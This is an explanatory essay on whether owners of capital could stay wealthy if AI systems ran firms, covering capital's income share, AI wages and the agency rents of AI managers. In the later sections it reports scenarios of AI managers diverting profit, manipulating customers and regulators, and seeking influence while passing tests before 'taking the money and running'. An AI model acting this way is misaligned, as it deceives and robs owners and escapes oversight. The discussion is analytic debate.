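# Could owners stay wealthy if AI systems ran their firms?

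## The claim, its terms and the six premises it rests on

Some economists and AI researchers expect AI to eventually do nearly all paid work, including running companies. People would then earn little from work, and their incomes would depend on what they own. One view is that people with capital (shares, land, buildings, machines) would live very well, because output would be enormous and they would need only a small part of it to get what they want. Critics expect owners to lose their share of the world's wealth, their say over how firms use it, or eventually the property itself.

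Suppose a woman holds shares in a company that makes medicines. AI systems plan its research, run its factories, bargain with its suppliers and decide each quarter how much to invest and how much to pay out. The company has no human staff or chief executive. The shareholder has no job, since nobody needs her labour, and she lives on the dividends. Could she and her heirs go on living that way?

### The terms

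An AI-run firm is one in which AI systems make the management decisions as well as doing the routine tasks. A bank is not AI-run if software screens its loan applications but a human board decides which markets to enter. Full automation means that AI systems and robots can do every job in the economy at least as well and as cheaply as people can. AI-run firms might arrive well before full automation, since a firm could have an AI chief executive and human cleaners. A law might also require firms to keep human directors long after machines could do the job better. The medicine company is AI-run and operates in a fully automated economy.

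An owner is a person with a legal right to the profits of firms or to other income-earning assets, such as farmland or government bonds. A retired teacher with a stake in a pension fund is an owner, but the claim about owners staying wealthy does not cover someone who has only a wage.

A firm's surplus is the value of its output minus the cost of the inputs needed to make it. If the medicine company sells its output for $100 million a year and spends $60 million on electricity, chips, materials and other inputs, its surplus is $40 million. Some of it may reach shareholders as dividends, and some may stay in the firm as investment, which also belongs to them. The state may tax it, and some may go to whoever runs the firm.

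Economists have terms for that last possibility. They call the person who delegates a task the principal and the one who carries it out the agent. An agency rent is what a manager gets beyond the pay needed to hire it, because the owner cannot see or check everything it does. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* points out that AI researchers face a very similar problem in getting agents to try to do what people want them to do. An aligned AI system tries to do what the person it acts for intends.

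*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) explains why building such a system is hard by comparing the task to writing an employment contract. No contract can cover every situation that may come up at work, and a designer likewise can't specify a reward that covers every situation an AI system may meet. So the designer of a system that optimises very well may still not know what it is optimising. Alignment also leaves open whose intentions count. An AI manager could faithfully serve a founder who holds most of the votes and do little for the woman with a few hundred shares.

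### Three meanings of staying wealthy

"Wealthy" has at least three meanings here. Absolute wealth is what an owner can buy. Relative wealth is the owner's share of all wealth. Control is the owner's power to decide what firms and institutions do.

Suppose the world's wealth grows a thousandfold over the shareholder's lifetime, while her share of it falls by 99 percent. At unchanged prices, she can buy ten times as much as before. Her purchasing power and her share could change in this way whether or not she can get the AI chief executive replaced.

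Constitutional monarchs show that a person's standard of living can stay high while their share of wealth and their power fall. Such a king has palaces, staff and excellent doctors, but he holds a much smaller share of the nation's wealth than his ancestors did, and he signs the laws that parliament sends him. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who doubts that owners of capital would keep their position, raised the example in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He asked how kings who began by owning everything ended up as figureheads "capturing only a very small surplus". People who think owners would do well out of AI and people who think they would do badly may both have this king in mind, the first group looking at his comfort and the second at his loss of almost all his power.

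A pensioner with an index fund, which holds a small share of every large listed company, loses less than the king did. Her holding grows roughly in line with the stock market, provided she does not spend too much of the return. But she decides as little as he does, and probably could not name most of the companies she partly owns.

### Where the claim comes from

The claim rests on a simple model of how wealth accumulates. Next year's resources come mostly from this year's, and whoever controls a resource controls what it produces. If everybody reinvests everything, the economy grows and nobody's share changes, so a person with 1 percent of the world's resources keeps 1 percent indefinitely. If some people spend part of their return, their share gradually passes to those who save more, until the most patient savers hold almost everything.

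The simple model is plainly wrong as history, mainly because the most important resource has been people. A rich family could buy a mill, but it could not own the next generation of millers, and it had only modest influence over what its own grandchildren did with the money. Machine intelligence would weaken this objection, because once machines do the work, somebody can own the resources that matter outright, along with what they produce. The simple model might then become roughly true for the first time.

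*Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, makes a recent case of this kind. It starts from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that the rich save more and can get better returns, so without strong redistribution, inequality tends to rise through the generations until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. Trammell and Patel think he was probably wrong about the past, because labour and capital have needed each other. In the paper's example, hammers lose value when there are too few hands to use them, and the hands gain value. So capital could not pile up without also raising wages. Full automation would remove that limit on inequality, and Patel says the likely result is that the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors end up "controlling all the galaxies".

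Discussions of slow AI progress often present a gentler picture, in which humanity as a whole becomes a class of rentiers, people who live on income from property and contribute almost no work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) gave critics of that picture a fuller theory in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They use "gradual disempowerment" to mean a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human labour and thought, without any sudden seizure of power.

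One reply to the paper defended the rentiers by comparing them to shareholders in today's public companies. Those shareholders have little idea what their company does from day to day, but they still get most of the surplus back, and other people are glad to buy the shares. On this view, there is no reason to expect a company with AI managers to treat its shareholders any worse.

### The six premises

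The stock market reply covers only one step of the argument, from the firm's profit to the shareholder's account. The full argument that owners could stay wealthy has six premises.

1. Income goes to capital, and people own the capital. Under full automation, firms have no reason to hire a person who costs more than a machine, so profits, rents and interest take the place of wages. Economists call the part of total income that goes to owners of assets, and not to workers, the capital share. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, use "capital dominance" for the extreme case in which owners receive the whole of national income. They derive a condition that decides whether it arises, which means that automation alone does not guarantee it. The premise also fails if AI systems acquire property rights, that is, legal rights to own assets and keep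 the income for themselves.

2. AI managers pass most of the profit on to owners. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has expressed the fear that agency rents would grow with the capability of AI systems until people were worse off than before. The economist Robin Hanson answers in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that he knows of nothing in the large academic literature on agency that supports losses on that scale. He imagines a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who must choose somebody to manage the family fortune. In the passage that *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* quotes, Hanson says that it is far from obvious that the child does worse, on average, by picking a smarter agent.

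3. Owners' wealth grows even if their share of the total falls. Some new capital will go to others, such as the founders of new firms, and the existing owners' share then shrinks. This is dilution. An owner's wealth is her share multiplied by the total, so it still rises whenever the total grows by a larger factor than the share shrinks. Sceptics doubt, among other things, that ordinary investors could buy into the fastest-growing parts of such an economy at all.

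4. What owners want costs a small part of output. This premise is about human beings more than machines. Some wants are satiable, meaning that a limited amount of resources meets them almost fully; warmth is an example, and so is a cure for an infection. An insatiable want always gains from more. Then there are positional goods, which people value because others have less of them. Rank is one and the best beach is another, and a thousandfold rise in output does not create a second best beach.

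5. The goals of AI systems and of rivals leave room for that small part. A modest want can still go unmet if somebody else has a use for the same land or energy and can pay more. AI systems need not be devoted to human welfare for this premise to hold. It is enough if their goals, and those of the people, firms and states that compete with the owner, do not call for the last few percent of everything.

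6. Courts and governments go on honouring property claims. A share is an entry in a register, and it buys dinner only while companies, courts and police treat the entry as binding. Kulveit and his co-authors doubt that institutions would keep serving people whose work they no longer need.

Several of these premises concern ways of losing money and are easy to confuse. Premise 2 fails if the AI managers of the medicine company divert its profit to their own projects. Premise 5 fails if they pay out all the profit, but AI-run firms bid up the price of land and electricity until the shareholder cannot afford a heated house, even though nobody has broken a law or disobeyed an instruction. Premise 6 fails if a government cancels her shares. An aligned manager protects her against the diverted profit but may not protect her against the other two losses.

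How strongly the premises must hold depends on which kind of wealth an owner hopes to keep. To keep her absolute wealth she needs all six, but some only in a weak form. If the company's profit grows a thousandfold, its AI managers could waste half of it and she would still receive five hundred times her old dividend. The premise that property claims are honoured must hold in full, at least for an owner with no other income, because a cancelled share pays nothing, however rich the economy has become.

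Under premise 3 an owner's fortune grows, but to keep her relative wealth it must grow as fast as the world's total. Small losses matter a great deal because they compound. An owner whose share shrinks by 1 percent a year has about 37 percent of it left after a century. Managers must therefore pass on nearly all the profit, and rivals must leave her whole share, not just enough to live on. Human wants no longer have to be cheap, though it still helps if they are, since an owner who spends little of her income can reinvest the rest.

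The six premises do not imply that owners have control. All six could be true of a shareholder who has never influenced a decision. To have control, she would also need to be able to find out what the AI managers are doing, judge whether it serves her, and replace them if it does not. An owner who only wants to live well may still depend on somebody's control, though not necessarily her own. If she has no influence over courts, legislatures or police, premise 6 holds only for as long as those who do have influence want it to.

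### The main positions

Trammell and Patel argue that owners keep most of the surplus, and that the largest part eventually goes to the most patient among them. A second view is that owners grow rich while their share shrinks, perhaps towards zero. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people could lose both their wealth and their influence.

People who accept a shrinking share do not always regret it. In a comment under Kulveit's post *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Matthew Barnett observes that groups have often lost relative power because of economic growth. His main example is the aristocracy, which lost influence with the Industrial Revolution, and he notes that people do not generally think of this as a bad thing.

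*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a review of the paper, takes a grimmer view. It expects AI systems to hold an ever larger share of real resources and thinks humans would be unlikely to survive this for long. In the discussion below the review, one of the paper's authors compares humans to monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who sincerely argue their case, but these representatives cannot always create wealth as freely as other humans do, and they shrink to a small, weak constituency. Companies and the government keep bidding for the forest or taxing it, until even the monkeys with index funds have to sell and then go bankrupt paying rent.

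## Why income would go to the owners of capital

The shareholder in the medicine company can live on dividends only if firms pay their income to owners, and most of it still goes to workers. Trammell and Patel put the share of income going to capital in developed countries at between 20 and 40 percent historically. The first premise holds only if that share rises a long way and the capital belongs to people rather than AI systems.

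### Machines as substitutes for workers

Whether capital's share of income rises as machines accumulate depends on how easily firms can use them in place of workers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which compares how much firms change their mix of equipment and workers with how much relative prices change. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) describes firms that use 20 percent more equipment per worker when wages rise 10 percent relative to the cost of equipment. Their elasticity is about 2, but it would be about 0.5 if they used only 5 percent more.

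The standard formula for an economy with a fixed elasticity is the CES production function, short for constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [a·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, σ is the elasticity and a is the weight of capital. If a machine and a worker each earn what the last one hired adds to output, then

capital's share ÷ labour's share = [a/(1−a)] × (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

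The exponent is positive when σ is above 1 and negative when it is below 1. In an economy where the capital share is 40 percent, the ratio of capital's share to labor's is 40 to 60, or 0.67. If each worker then gets 100 times as much capital and σ is 2, the exponent is one half, so the ratio grows tenfold to 6.7 and the capital share rises to about 87 percent. If σ is 0.5 instead, the exponent is −1, so the ratio falls to a hundredth of its starting value and the capital share drops below 1 percent.

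| Elasticity | Capital share | Output | Wage per worker | Total income of capital owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 21 times as high | 4.6 times as high | 46 times as high |
| 1 | 40% | 6.3 times as high | 6.3 times as high | 6.3 times as high |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 1.7 times as high | 2.7 times as high | 3% of the old level |

In the bottom row, having a hundred times as much capital makes the owners much poorer. Trammell and Patel explain this with a desert where a few people own all the oases. An owner who digs a new oasis earns more. But if they all dig until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls by a larger factor than the quantity rises, and their combined income shrinks. Wages rise in every row, so a falling labour share does not by itself make workers poorer.

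Full automation would put the economy in the top row or beyond it, because machines could run other machines. Suppose a million workers and a million robots each produce the same amount. No firm will pay a worker more than a robot costs for the same work, so the workers and the robots' owners each get half of all income. Once there are 99 million robots, the workers get 1 percent, even if nobody's wage has fallen. The elasticity in this example is infinite, because even a small difference in cost makes firms switch completely.

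### Why the past may be a poor guide

Trammell and Patel accept that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour has so far been below 1. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital is not highly substitutable for labour, at least in the United States. Among countries with equally advanced technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have a smaller share of income going to capital, which fits the oasis story.

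They also look at what inventors choose to work on. A firm with a hundred workers and a thousand equivalent robots would gain ten times as much from making the robots 1 percent better as from making the workers 1 percent better. But most innovation saves labour, which suggests that labour is the scarce input. And if capital could already grow without more workers, each new technology could permanently raise the growth rate, but the richest economies have grown at a roughly steady rate for centuries.

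Piketty's evidence that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is above 1 comes from mid-twentieth-century Britain and France. Both had less capital relative to output than before or since, and capital's share of income dipped. An elasticity below 1 would have pushed that share up. Trammell and Patel reply that both countries regulated capital unusually heavily at the time. They add that the pattern disappears once the figures exclude housing and correct for depreciation and the changing prices of capital goods.

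All of this evidence comes from machines that needed people, so it supports the claim about the past but offers very little support for a claim about machines that don't. For the future, Trammell and Patel rely on the prediction that somebody will eventually automate all work because doing so would be so valuable. They point to a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose answers gave a median date for full automation just after 2100 and a 25 percent chance of it by 2058. AI systems have improved a great deal since that survey.

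In the United States, workers' share of income has already fallen, and the share going to corporate profits has risen. The official estimate of the labour share was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, down from 63.9 percent in early 2000 and the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*). On a different measure, workers' pay and benefits fell to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*. Domestic corporate profits before tax reached a record 13.2 percent, compared with an average of 9 percent in the year before the pandemic.

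These figures are weak evidence that AI has changed the elasticity. Labour's share peaked around 1970, long before anyone used AI at work, and economists have blamed its decline since then on globalisation, weaker unions and the rise of a few very profitable firms. A firm with few competitors can raise its profits at its workers' expense even when machines are poor substitutes for them. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) names AI only as a potential cause.

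### How far the capital share would rise

Albrecht finds it plausible that AI will push the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1 and raise the capital share. But he objects to Trammell and Patel concluding from this that the share will reach 100 percent, which is a much stronger claim. He thinks that could happen either if machines become perfect substitutes for people or if capital grows without limit while labour keeps some value.

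A worker who can do a robot's job still produces what the robot produces, as in the example with a million workers, so he isn't quite right that perfect substitution would make labour worthless however much capital there is. Labour's share falls only as robots multiply or get cheaper, so both routes depend on how much capital the economy builds.

People add to the capital stock only while the return on new capital covers depreciation and the return savers require. In the CES example with an elasticity of 2, if all the capital is worth three years of output, a 40 percent share gives owners about 13 percent a year before depreciation. If machines lose 7 percent of their value a year and savers require 3 percent on top, the stock stops growing when the return before depreciation falls to 10 percent, which happens once capital per worker has roughly tripled. With no other change in technology,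 the capital share settles at about 53 percent.

Albrecht thinks AI would make this hurdle much higher, because rapid progress makes old machines obsolete. Trammell and Patel themselves cite an estimate that GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems, lose 30 percent of their value a year, compared with the traditional rule of thumb of 5 to 10 percent for capital. Adding 3 percent to compensate owners for waiting brings the hurdle to 33 percent. For capital to grow without limit, the stock of machines would have to produce more than 33 percent of its own value every year, however large it became.

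Capital today produces far less than a third of its own value each year, but in an automated economy it may produce that much. A complex of robot factories, mines and power stations would easily exceed that rate if it could build a copy of itself in a year, though nobody knows whether it could. Land or energy might run short first, as Albrecht notes, but the income would then go to the owners of the land or energy, not to workers.

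How well capital substitutes for labour matters during the transition to full automation, which could take decades. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, asks why anyone would study this in a world where capital has already replaced labour, which is a fair question about the end state. Bond and Kremens model the transition. In their model, the tasks in the economy complement each other, with an elasticity of substitution σ below 1, and machines take over a fixed fraction θ of the remaining human tasks each year. Every automated task makes the remaining human ones more valuable, so wages rise, and labour keeps its share if they grow by at least θ/(1−σ) a year. If machines took over 1 percent of the remaining tasks a year and σ were 0.5, wages would have to grow by 2 percent a year to keep labour's share steady.

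A rough calibration in a September 2024 draft put the American pace of automation below the speed at which all income would go to capital. Below that speed, labour keeps a stable share of income permanently, even though the fraction of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero. The estimate is too old to be good evidence of the current pace.

For most owners, which assets collect the income matters more than whether capital's share is 70 percent or 100 percent. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) separate physical capital from the thinking that directs it, which can be done by people or software. The two complement each other. Software is easy to copy, so once AI can do all the thinking, hardware becomes the slowest-growing essential input. In their framework, the income share of compute, robots and other physical capital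 then rises towards 100 percent. An investor who owned only the rights to an AI model could end up with less than one who owned the data centre.

### Paying for a human being

Some buyers want a person to do the work. A robot pianist might play perfectly and still disappoint someone who came to hear a human. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026), Trammell calls such goods "human-intrinsic" and begins by showing how strong this objection is.

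He imagines a consumer whose satisfaction is

10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. Machines can give this person up to 10 units of satisfaction, and people can give at most 1. Now hold human services at one unit, since the number of people is limited, and let machine-made goods multiply. If prices follow the satisfaction that one more unit gives, the consumer spends about 9 percent of the budget on human services when K is 1. At K = 5 it is 52 percent, and at K = 10 it is 99 percent. Even a mild taste for human company could drive labour's share up to nearly everything, because another warehouse of machine-made goods eventually adds almost nothing.

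Trammell's main answer is that machines will make new kinds of goods as well as more goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have used the same formula, with horses, cheese and yurts in place of K and songs in place of L, to forecast that people would one day spend nearly all their money on singers. Songs still take about as much labour as they did then, but singers receive a tiny share of spending because people invented cars and telephones and spent the money on those. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 percent of American GDP, and wages in that sector come to less than 0.6 percent.

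Coca-Cola's original drink similarly lost market share as other firms developed drinks that some customers liked better. It had over half of American soda sales in 1940 and has under a fifth today, although its maker could set the supply at the most profitable level.

Human services also compete for customers' time. A concert takes up an evening, and people might skip it even if tickets were free when they could spend that evening on entertainment far better than anything now available. Some machine services also keep their value as they become more plentiful because buyers use them against each other, as when an army needs more weapons because its enemy has more.

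Trammell concedes that labour could be an exception, since people pay more to watch humans play chess than to watch stronger computers play it. His analogies are also weaker than they look, because few people who switched from Coca-Cola minded that their new drink was a different brand, while people may care much more whether a friend, a priest or a nurse is human. He replies that haircuts and nursing have kept their share because no machine could do them, but this leaves open how much people will pay for a human once a machine can. On balance, he expects the preference for human work to slow the fall in labour's share of income but not reverse it.

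If he is wrong, owners do not become poor. The medicine company's shareholder would find live concerts expensive, but she could still buy more machine-made food, housing and medicine than she could use.

### If AI systems earned wages

Even if nearly all income went to capital, it would reach people only if people owned the capital. Zvi thinks Trammell and Patel assume, without saying so, that people will own it, that the universe will keep supporting human life, that people can make sensible investment decisions when AI systems far outthink them, and that everyone will respect private property indefinitely at any scale. He writes that the conclusion is "basic math" if one accepts all this, but he doubts that one should.

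Trammell and Patel could reply that they set out only to explore what follows if growth comes to depend on capital. Listing their assumptions does not show that they are false, and each needs a separate argument. Zvi does give one about ownership. He argues that if the law lets AI systems own capital, the systems tasked with accumulating it will earn the best returns and end up owning all of it.

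In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson doesn't see why competition would push anyone to let AI systems own capital. He says a person can compete just as hard by telling an AI system to make as much money as possible and never checking on it, while keeping the money in their own name. He also considers three possibilities for AI wages and argues that people would be better off in each.

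In the simplest case, a firm pays for chips and electricity but pays the AI itself nothing, as with any other machine, so everything left over is capital income. This requires that AI systems have no legal right to keep income and that they don't take it in practice.

Davidson's second possibility is that AI systems earn wages but can save nothing, because they are easy to copy. Suppose one earns $5 an hour and costs $2 an hour to run. People will run more copies until competition brings the pay down to about $2. The whole wage then goes to the owner of the compute as rent. The economist Thomas Malthus described the same trap for human populations, with births in place of copying.

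This argument depends on compute that can expand quickly, software that anyone may copy, and people owning the hardware. If chips are scarce, the price of compute rises, which benefits chip owners. If one AI system has skills or data that nobody can copy, it can charge more than its running costs and save the difference. An AI system that owns its chips also keeps the rent it would otherwise pay to use them. Some ordinary companies earn more than their costs for decades and grow very large, even though competition pushes their revenue down towards those costs.

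The last possibility is that AI systems earn well above their running costs and governments tax them. Davidson suggests a rate above 50 percent. If AI systems earned 60 percent of all income and people earned 40 percent, a 50 percent tax on the AI systems would leave people with 70 percent. This would require a government that can find the income, is not controlled by the AI systems, and passes the money on to people. Because the money would go through the state, shareholders would receive their part as citizens rather than as owners. The AI systems would still keep 30 percent, and if they saved it while people spent theirs, the balance would slowly shift toward the AI systems.

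Growiec and colleagues note that inequality among people in a country is the same whether a given share of income goes to foreigners or to autonomous AI systems, since either way those people don't receive it. In Davidson's cases, owners therefore have a good deal of protection if the AI systems are aligned, but he acknowledges that misaligned systems making spending decisions for people could break the argument.

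### One owner's $100,000

Suppose a woman owns assets worth $100,000 that earn 30 percent a year after depreciation and inflation. Each year she spends 5 percent of what she had at the start of the year, so her wealth grows by 25 percent a year. After 20 years she has 100,000 × 1.25^20, or about $8.7 million. The $5,000 she spends in the first year is not much to live on, but after 20 years the same 5 percent is more than $430,000 a year.

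She ends with about $670,000 at a 15 percent return, about $265,000 at 10 percent, and still has $100,000 at 5 percent.

Trammell and Patel think interest rates under full automation would probably be many times higher than 5 percent, but there are good reasons to expect a saver to earn less than 30 percent. If a machine earns 30 percent of its price in a year but loses 30 percent of its value to obsolescence, its owner has gained nothing. If investment catches up with its opportunities, as in Albrecht's account, the return after depreciation settles at the 3 to 5 percent he thinks savers need in exchange for waiting to spend their money. The highest returns may also come from private firms that the saver can't invest in, and taxes would take part of what she earns.

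A rise in interest rates can also hurt her at the start. Suppose her $100,000 is in a bond that pays $5,000 a year forever, when interest rates are 5 percent. If new investments begin to earn 30 percent, nobody will pay more than about $16,700 for her bond, because that sum now earns $5,000 a year elsewhere. Her income hasn't changed, but the bond has lost five sixths of its market value. If she sells it, reinvests the money at 30 percent and spends 5 percent of it a year, she has about $1.4 million after 20 years, instead of the $8.7 million she would have had if she had started with $100,000 in cash.

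Shares have some protection against high interest rates because their dividends can grow. A share that pays $5,000 next year is still worth $100,000 at an interest rate of 30 percent if investors expect its dividend to grow by 25 percent a year. Shares in firms that fall behind because of AI would not have this protection. Trammell and Patel accept that stock prices in general might fall even as the dividends from an index fund rise, and they think the dividends matter more for income. That is true for owners who can wait, but the price matters more to someone who has to sell in the first year to pay for an operation.

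### Who owns capital now

Many people don't have $100,000 to start with. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and about 42 percent held no stock in 2022. Trammell and Patel give the following breakdown of the public stock that American households owned in 2023.

| Households, by wealth | Part of all household-owned public stock |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
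| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest 50% | 1% |

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and, by Trammell and Patel's estimate, well over 0.9 for public stock. If all income went to capital and everyone's wealth were in one index fund of all the country's capital, income would be about as unequal as wealth is now. In practice it would probably be more unequal, because the assets likely to gain most have the fewest owners. Growiec and colleagues expect ownership of AI services to be even more concentrated, since only a handful of companies can afford to train the leading models.

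Countries differ in the same way. Poor countries have been catching up for about 75 years by bringing in machines and know-how to make their plentiful labour more productive. Full automation would remove most of the advantage of having plentiful labour, and a country's income per person would then roughly follow the capital it started with. Oil or minerals would help some countries, but natural resources now earn only about 5 percent of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries.

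Real estate, usually the family home, makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. Trammell and Patel doubt that an ordinary house would gain much from automation. It doesn't make chips, robots or power, and the very rich of the future are unlikely to want one of the million or so single-family homes around Kansas City. Most of its value comes from an ageing building and, in cities, from closeness to other people, rather than from the land itself. The median American house costs about $411,000, which would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Closeness to other people is also worth less when nobody has to live near a job. A family that owns its home could still live there rent-free, but it would need other income to buy food.

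## How much of the profit AI managers would pass on to owners

That other income would have to come from firms, and managers have a large say in how much of a firm's profit reaches its owners. They choose the suppliers, decide what to invest in and report the firm's annual results. Owners have depended on managers in this way for centuries, and economists have worked out in some detail what it costs them.

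### The price of an honest manager

An owner who hires a manager faces two problems. The manager knows things about itself that she doesn't know when she hires it, as the seller of a used car may know about a faulty gearbox. This is called hidden information. She also can't see what the manager does when she isn't looking, which is called hidden action. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) describes both problems in groups of AI systems where one assigns work to the others.

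Their example of hidden action is a goldmine whose owner can't see how hard the miner works. A good find is worth $2,000 and a poor one $500. Hard work raises the chance of a good find from one third to two thirds, which is worth an extra $500 to the owner on average. A miner on a fixed wage has no reason to work hard, but a bonus for good finds can give him one.

The same reasoning gives the size of a manager's agency rent. Suppose a manager that works faithfully makes the year a success with probability p. If it diverts some effort to a project of its own, it gains something worth B to it, and the chance of success falls to q. The owner sees only whether the year was a success, so all she can do is pay a bonus w after a good year. The manager has no money of its own, so she can't fine it after a bad one. Working faithfully earns the manager pw on average, while diverting effort earns it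 qw + B. It therefore works faithfully if

pw ≥ qw + B, which means w ≥ B/(p − q)

The owner offers the smallest bonus that works and pays it with probability p, so the manager can expect to receive

pB/(p − q)

If the manager would have taken the job for nothing, all of this is rent.

Let B be $1 million and p be 0.9. If diverting effort cuts the chance of success to 0.6, the bonus has to be about $3.3 million and the expected rent is $3 million. If it cuts the chance only to 0.85, the bonus has to be $20 million and the expected rent is $18 million. Diversion does less harm in the second case, but the owner can infer very little about the manager's honesty from a good year, so she has to offer a much larger bonus to keep it honest.

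She doesn't have to make the offer, though. Say a successful year at the medicine company brings in a surplus of $40 million and a failed year brings in nothing. A faithful manager that wanted no pay would then earn the shareholders $36 million a year on average. If diversion lowers the chance of success to 0.6, it costs them $12 million, so a $3 million bonus to prevent it is worth paying. If it lowers the chance to 0.85, it costs them only $2 million, so they should tolerate it rather than pay an $18 million bonus. They can choose the cheaper option in each case, which keeps their losses modest.

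The losses grow when the manager has many ways to cheat. For example, it might find ten diversions, each worth $1 million to it and each lowering the chance of success by five percentage points.

| What the manager can do | Expected cost of a bonus that prevents it | Expected cost of putting up with it | What shareholders keep out of $36 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diversion, chance of success falls to 0.6 | $3 million | $12 million | $33 million |
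| One diversion, chance of success falls to 0.85 | $18 million | $2 million | $34 million |
| Ten diversions, chance of success falls to 0.4 | $18 million | $20 million | $18 million |

In the bottom row, the shareholders lose half of their profit even though they choose the cheaper option.

Competition between managers can return some of this rent to the owner. If several equally good managers want a job that carries a $3 million rent, the owner could auction it, and each manager should be willing to bid up to $3 million. Few people have that much money, and an AI system without property has none, but a company that supplies AI managers could pay for the contract and collect the bonuses. The supplier would then have a strong reason to keep the manager honest, and would probably be better at it than the shareholders.

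If there is only one good supplier, however, it has the bargaining power and can charge a fee that takes most of the extra profit its managers create, even if every one of them is perfectly honest. The fee is an ordinary monopoly price, not an agency rent, and it goes to the supplier's own shareholders. Owners as a group therefore lose nothing, but a woman who owns shares only in the medicine company loses money.

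### Whether a cleverer manager is more dangerous

Paul Christiano's fear about agency is based on some goals being easier to measure than others. An AI system can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because it can check how he votes, but it can't learn that way how to help him work out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants. Profit is also easy to measure, and Christiano expects automated companies to end up raising it by manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extorting and stealing. Investors who want to do some good with their money would have advisers who "manipulate them into thinking they've had an impact."

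Christiano adds, in passages that Hanson quotes in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, that some AI systems may come to seek influence for its own sake. Such a system would do well on any test people set, because passing tests gains it influence. One day an automated company "may just take the money and run", and so many others might fail at the same time that people could not recover. A shareholder might do quite well for much of the time before this, because theft from customers can pay for dividends, but she would lose everything at the end.

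Hanson objects that agency losses should grow roughly in line with whatever people delegate. If agents produce twice as much for their owners, they probably also waste and keep about twice as much. For owners to end up poorer, the losses would have to grow much faster than the output. He lists the factors that economists have found make agency harder: actions and information that the owner and other agents can't see, noisy results, impatience and fear of risk, agents who are hard to replace, owners who can threaten extreme outcomes, and agents who can easily coordinate with each other. The list doesn't include intelligence, and most of the models predict modest rents even though they assume agents who reason perfectly.

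The factors Hanson lists could either raise or lower the rents that AI managers take. Anyone with the software can copy an AI manager, so each is easy to replace, which should lower rents. But copies of one system may also coordinate more easily than human managers do, and no owner can follow a manager that makes thousands of decisions a minute.

The assumption of perfect reasoning also helps him less than it seems to. The owner in these models usually reasons perfectly too, and she knows every action open to the manager. Very few models make the owner less rational than the manager, so economists may have found no harm from cleverer agents because hardly any have looked for it. In the example with ten diversions, cleverness matters because a cleverer manager finds more of them, and the owner can set the right bonus only if she knows what they are. If she doesn't realise that the manager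 can improve this year's results by cutting research that would pay off in ten years, the bonus she sets will reward it for doing so.

The models are also brittle, because a small change in how effort affects results can completely change the best contract. Nobody can therefore use them to estimate a general figure for the rents of AI managers. Hanson replies that critics can make this complaint about theory in any field, and that people who think AI is radically different from every other agent should have to argue for it. That is a fair reply to anyone who claims that economic theory predicts a disaster. But models in which owners and managers reason equally well are still very little help in understanding owners whose managers far outthink them.

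Child rulers and their adult advisers are examples of unequal pairs. Hanson's rich child choosing an adviser is twelve. Edward V of England was also twelve when his protector, the future Richard III, deposed him and probably had him killed. Athitayawong, king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, was ten when his chief administrator removed him after 36 days. But adult rulers have also lost power to the people around them. The former regent Cixi, for example, put the Guangxu Emperor of China under house arrest. So these cases would be strong evidence against relying on clever advisers only if children lost their thrones more often than adults did.

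Suppose nobody can punish the medicine company's manager, who can take the whole $40 million and be sure of keeping it. B is then $40 million and q is zero. A bonus that prevented the theft would cost $40 million on average, which is more than the $36 million the shareholders can expect to earn, so no bonus can solve this problem. Human fund managers could often empty their clients' accounts, but few do, largely because the police would come after them and a court would order them to give the money back.

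Economic models of agency mostly take this kind of enforcement for granted. Hanson's optimism therefore depends on courts still being able to catch and punish an AI manager. If people learned early, from a few small thefts, that they couldn't enforce contracts with AI managers, they would plausibly stop using them. That is less plausible if the managers behave well until most firms depend on them.

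Christiano doesn't think his scenario requires unusually high rents. Ordinary rents could be enough if AI systems saved them and used them to gain influence later. That would threaten the owners' share of wealth more than it would this year's dividend.

### Managers that don't want money

Bonuses and fines work on people because people want money. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) argues that the usual remedies for agency problems may therefore fail with AI systems, which pursue whatever their training has led them to pursue. But a system that wants only the owner's profit has no reason to divert any of it, so B is zero and the owner pays nothing to keep it honest. *An Economy of AI Agents* raises the possibility that designers could remove the wish to shirk, which would make much of the monitoring unnecessary.

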